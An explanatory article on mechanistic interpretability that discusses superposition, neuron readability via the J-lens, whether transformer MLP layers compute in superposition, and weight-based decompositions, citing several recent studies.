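A neuron can seem to represent a single feature when it is most active and still be in superposition, as many neurons were in the toy networks that computed absolute values. Weak activations are also common. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a small study of Gemma 2 2B, found that neurons were active above a threshold on 10% to 25% of tokens. The neurons with the largest estimated effects on the output behaved in a more structured way.

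The pruning tests suggest that weak activations have little effect on ordinary text. But a 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire studies, notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's rare second mode could matter a great deal in those situations, even if removing it hardly changes the average loss.

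Earlier attempts to train models with cleaner neurons ran into the same problem. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinearity with one called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

This favours a few large activations over many small ones. For three neurons with inputs 4, 1 and 1, the activations are about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. If all three inputs are 1, each activation is 1/3. A feature spread over many neurons therefore becomes much weaker, while a feature with its own neuron keeps almost all of its strength. The share of neurons that researchers could interpret at first glance rose from 35% to 60%.

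SoLU alone made the model worse at predicting text. Adding a normalization layer after it restored performance, but the researchers suspected this worked partly because normalization can scale small activations back up, which lets the model keep some features in superposition. Neurons that looked interpretable at their strongest activations might therefore also have carried other features at low activations.

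Another approach is to train transformers in which most weights are zero, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because a rotation would turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with hardly any. The circuits in these models are easier to read, but the models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Arora and colleagues suggest that mainstream designs may be moving in this direction for other reasons. Gated neurons may let a layer hold more features without becoming less sparse, and a mixture-of-experts layer uses only some of its neurons on each token.

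### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron's output is simpler to describe than the inputs that activate it, because its writing vector is fixed.

The writing vector is interpreted with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how small changes to the residual stream at one layer affect what the model computes later. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed matrix per layer. Multiplying a writing vector by this matrix shows which concepts the neuron promotes.

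For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs alone. The automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention "John".

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This should be rare, because if a neuron's writing vector combined "John" with an unrelated concept, every strong activation would add both, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs doesn't cause this problem as long as those inputs call for the same output.

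This result is consistent with the older findings about inputs, since the John neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, passwords and the Bible. A researcher who sees that the neuron is active knows that the model is promoting "John", but not which of the two subjects the text is about. The J-lens may also be less suited to neurons that mainly influence other neurons, because it describes vectors by the words they promote.

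Shone and Dunlap's other experiments address the remaining objections to neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it usually kept roughly the same meaning, so the neurons of most layers seem to write in a shared set of directions. They also confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

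In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by each neuron's description and output, without training anything. The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a keyword search or a similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents also do worse than supervised probes. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

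### Whether MLP layers compute in superposition

If neurons are mostly readable, MLP layers may not use superposition at all. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer compresses features in its residual stream but not in its neurons. The claim is about well-trained networks near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

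The argument comes from work on computation in superposition, where a layer with n neurons computes more than n functions of its input by spreading each function over several neurons. The toy models show that storing features this way is fairly easy, but computing with them is harder because errors in one step become inputs to the next. Linsefors's main reason is that superposition in both the residual stream and the neurons would cause too much interference.

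A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a layer computes T functions, each with its own pattern of neuron activity, and W_out has to read each result separately and write it along its own direction. We can put the readings in a T × T table, where entry (i, j) is the reading for function i when only function j is active with strength 1. The diagonal entries should be 1 and all others 0. But W_out is linear and sees only n neurons, so the table has rank at most n. The squared entries of such a table add up to at least T²/n. Subtracting the T correct readings on the diagonal and dividing by T leaves, for each active function, false readings whose squares add up to at least

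T/n − 1.

This is zero if the layer computes no more functions than it has neurons. If the layer computes ten times as many, the value is 9, so each active function causes false outputs with a combined length three times that of the correct output. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions and 50 active functions, the false outputs add noise of about √(9 × 50/4,096) = 0.33 to the reading of any other feature, compared with 0.11 from the correct outputs. If 32 layers did this and nothing removed the errors, the noise would grow to about 1.9, nearly twice the signal.

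A network could use nonlinearities to remove some of the noise, but Linsefors thinks this error correction probably isn't worthwhile, since the neurons it requires could do something else. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do, because all the layers share one stream, while each MLP layer has its own neurons.

However, the calculation assumes that the network reads out every function separately, which it may not do. W_out also maps each pattern of neurons directly to some direction in the stream, and if later layers learn to read whatever directions result, the false outputs mostly disappear. But then the layer's output directions can't be set freely, so it would be hard for two layers to add to the same feature. The finding that neurons write in roughly the same directions across layers suggests that these directions do matter, which gives Linsefors some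 support.

Evidence that small networks compute in superposition is mixed. The network that computed absolute values for 100 features with 40 neurons seems to do so, though only for one step. Another small model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and had a lower loss than it could reach by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that this advantage came from an unintended mixing matrix in the answers the model was trained to give, which arose because the residual stream mixed the model's inputs. The advantage grew with the magnitude of this matrix and vanished without it.

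Researchers disagree about whether each neuron represents a single feature. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. There is less disagreement about interference in the residual stream. The same paper notes that even if the features were perfect, the connections between them would interfere because they must pass through the low-dimensional stream.

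Models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't require superposition, because a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have about a million combinations, and a model could recall a fact from several neurons that each represent something related to it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists such compositional representations among the ways neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts fit this explanation.

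### Decomposing the weights

Linsefors's last reason depends on a third choice of units, besides neurons and latents. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts. It writes a weight matrix as a sum

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each component c reads along the vector v_c and writes along u_c. Training looks for components such that, on any one input, most of them can be removed without changing the network's output. The rows of W_in already give one such sum, with one component per neuron. The method is free to find a different one if it allows fewer components to be active.

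If an MLP layer computed more functions than it has neurons, we might expect the method to find more components than neurons. VPD, a version developed at Goodfire, finds fewer components in use than there are neurons, which Linsefors counts as evidence against superposition. This evidence depends on the accuracy of the method, which could miss rarely used components or merge several functions into one.

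Unlike SAE latents, the components have the advantage of being parts of the computation itself. The method also applies to attention layers, which have no neurons. But the components are learned in training, as SAE latents are, so researchers have to check whether another training run would find the same ones.

### Neuron outputs as a dictionary

The residual stream can be in superposition even if every neuron has a single job. The stream after the last layer is

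x = x₀ + (outputs of attention layers) + Σ_i h_i w_i,

where x₀ is the token's starting vector and the sum covers the neurons of every layer, with activations h_i and writing vectors w_i. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. The writing vectors therefore form an overcomplete dictionary with 108 directions for every dimension. The decoder of an SAE has the same form.

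This dictionary needs no training, and its contribution to the stream has no reconstruction error, but it requires many terms. Qwen3-14B needs about 187,000 neurons per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The Qwen team's SAEs use 50 or 100 active latents to describe the stream after any layer, but they lose some of the information.

Part of that difference comes from repetition. Many neurons in different layers can add to the representation of the same concept, and attention can bring in more of it from other tokens. A single latent for Texas could measure the total, whereas the neurons would show which parts of the model contributed to it.
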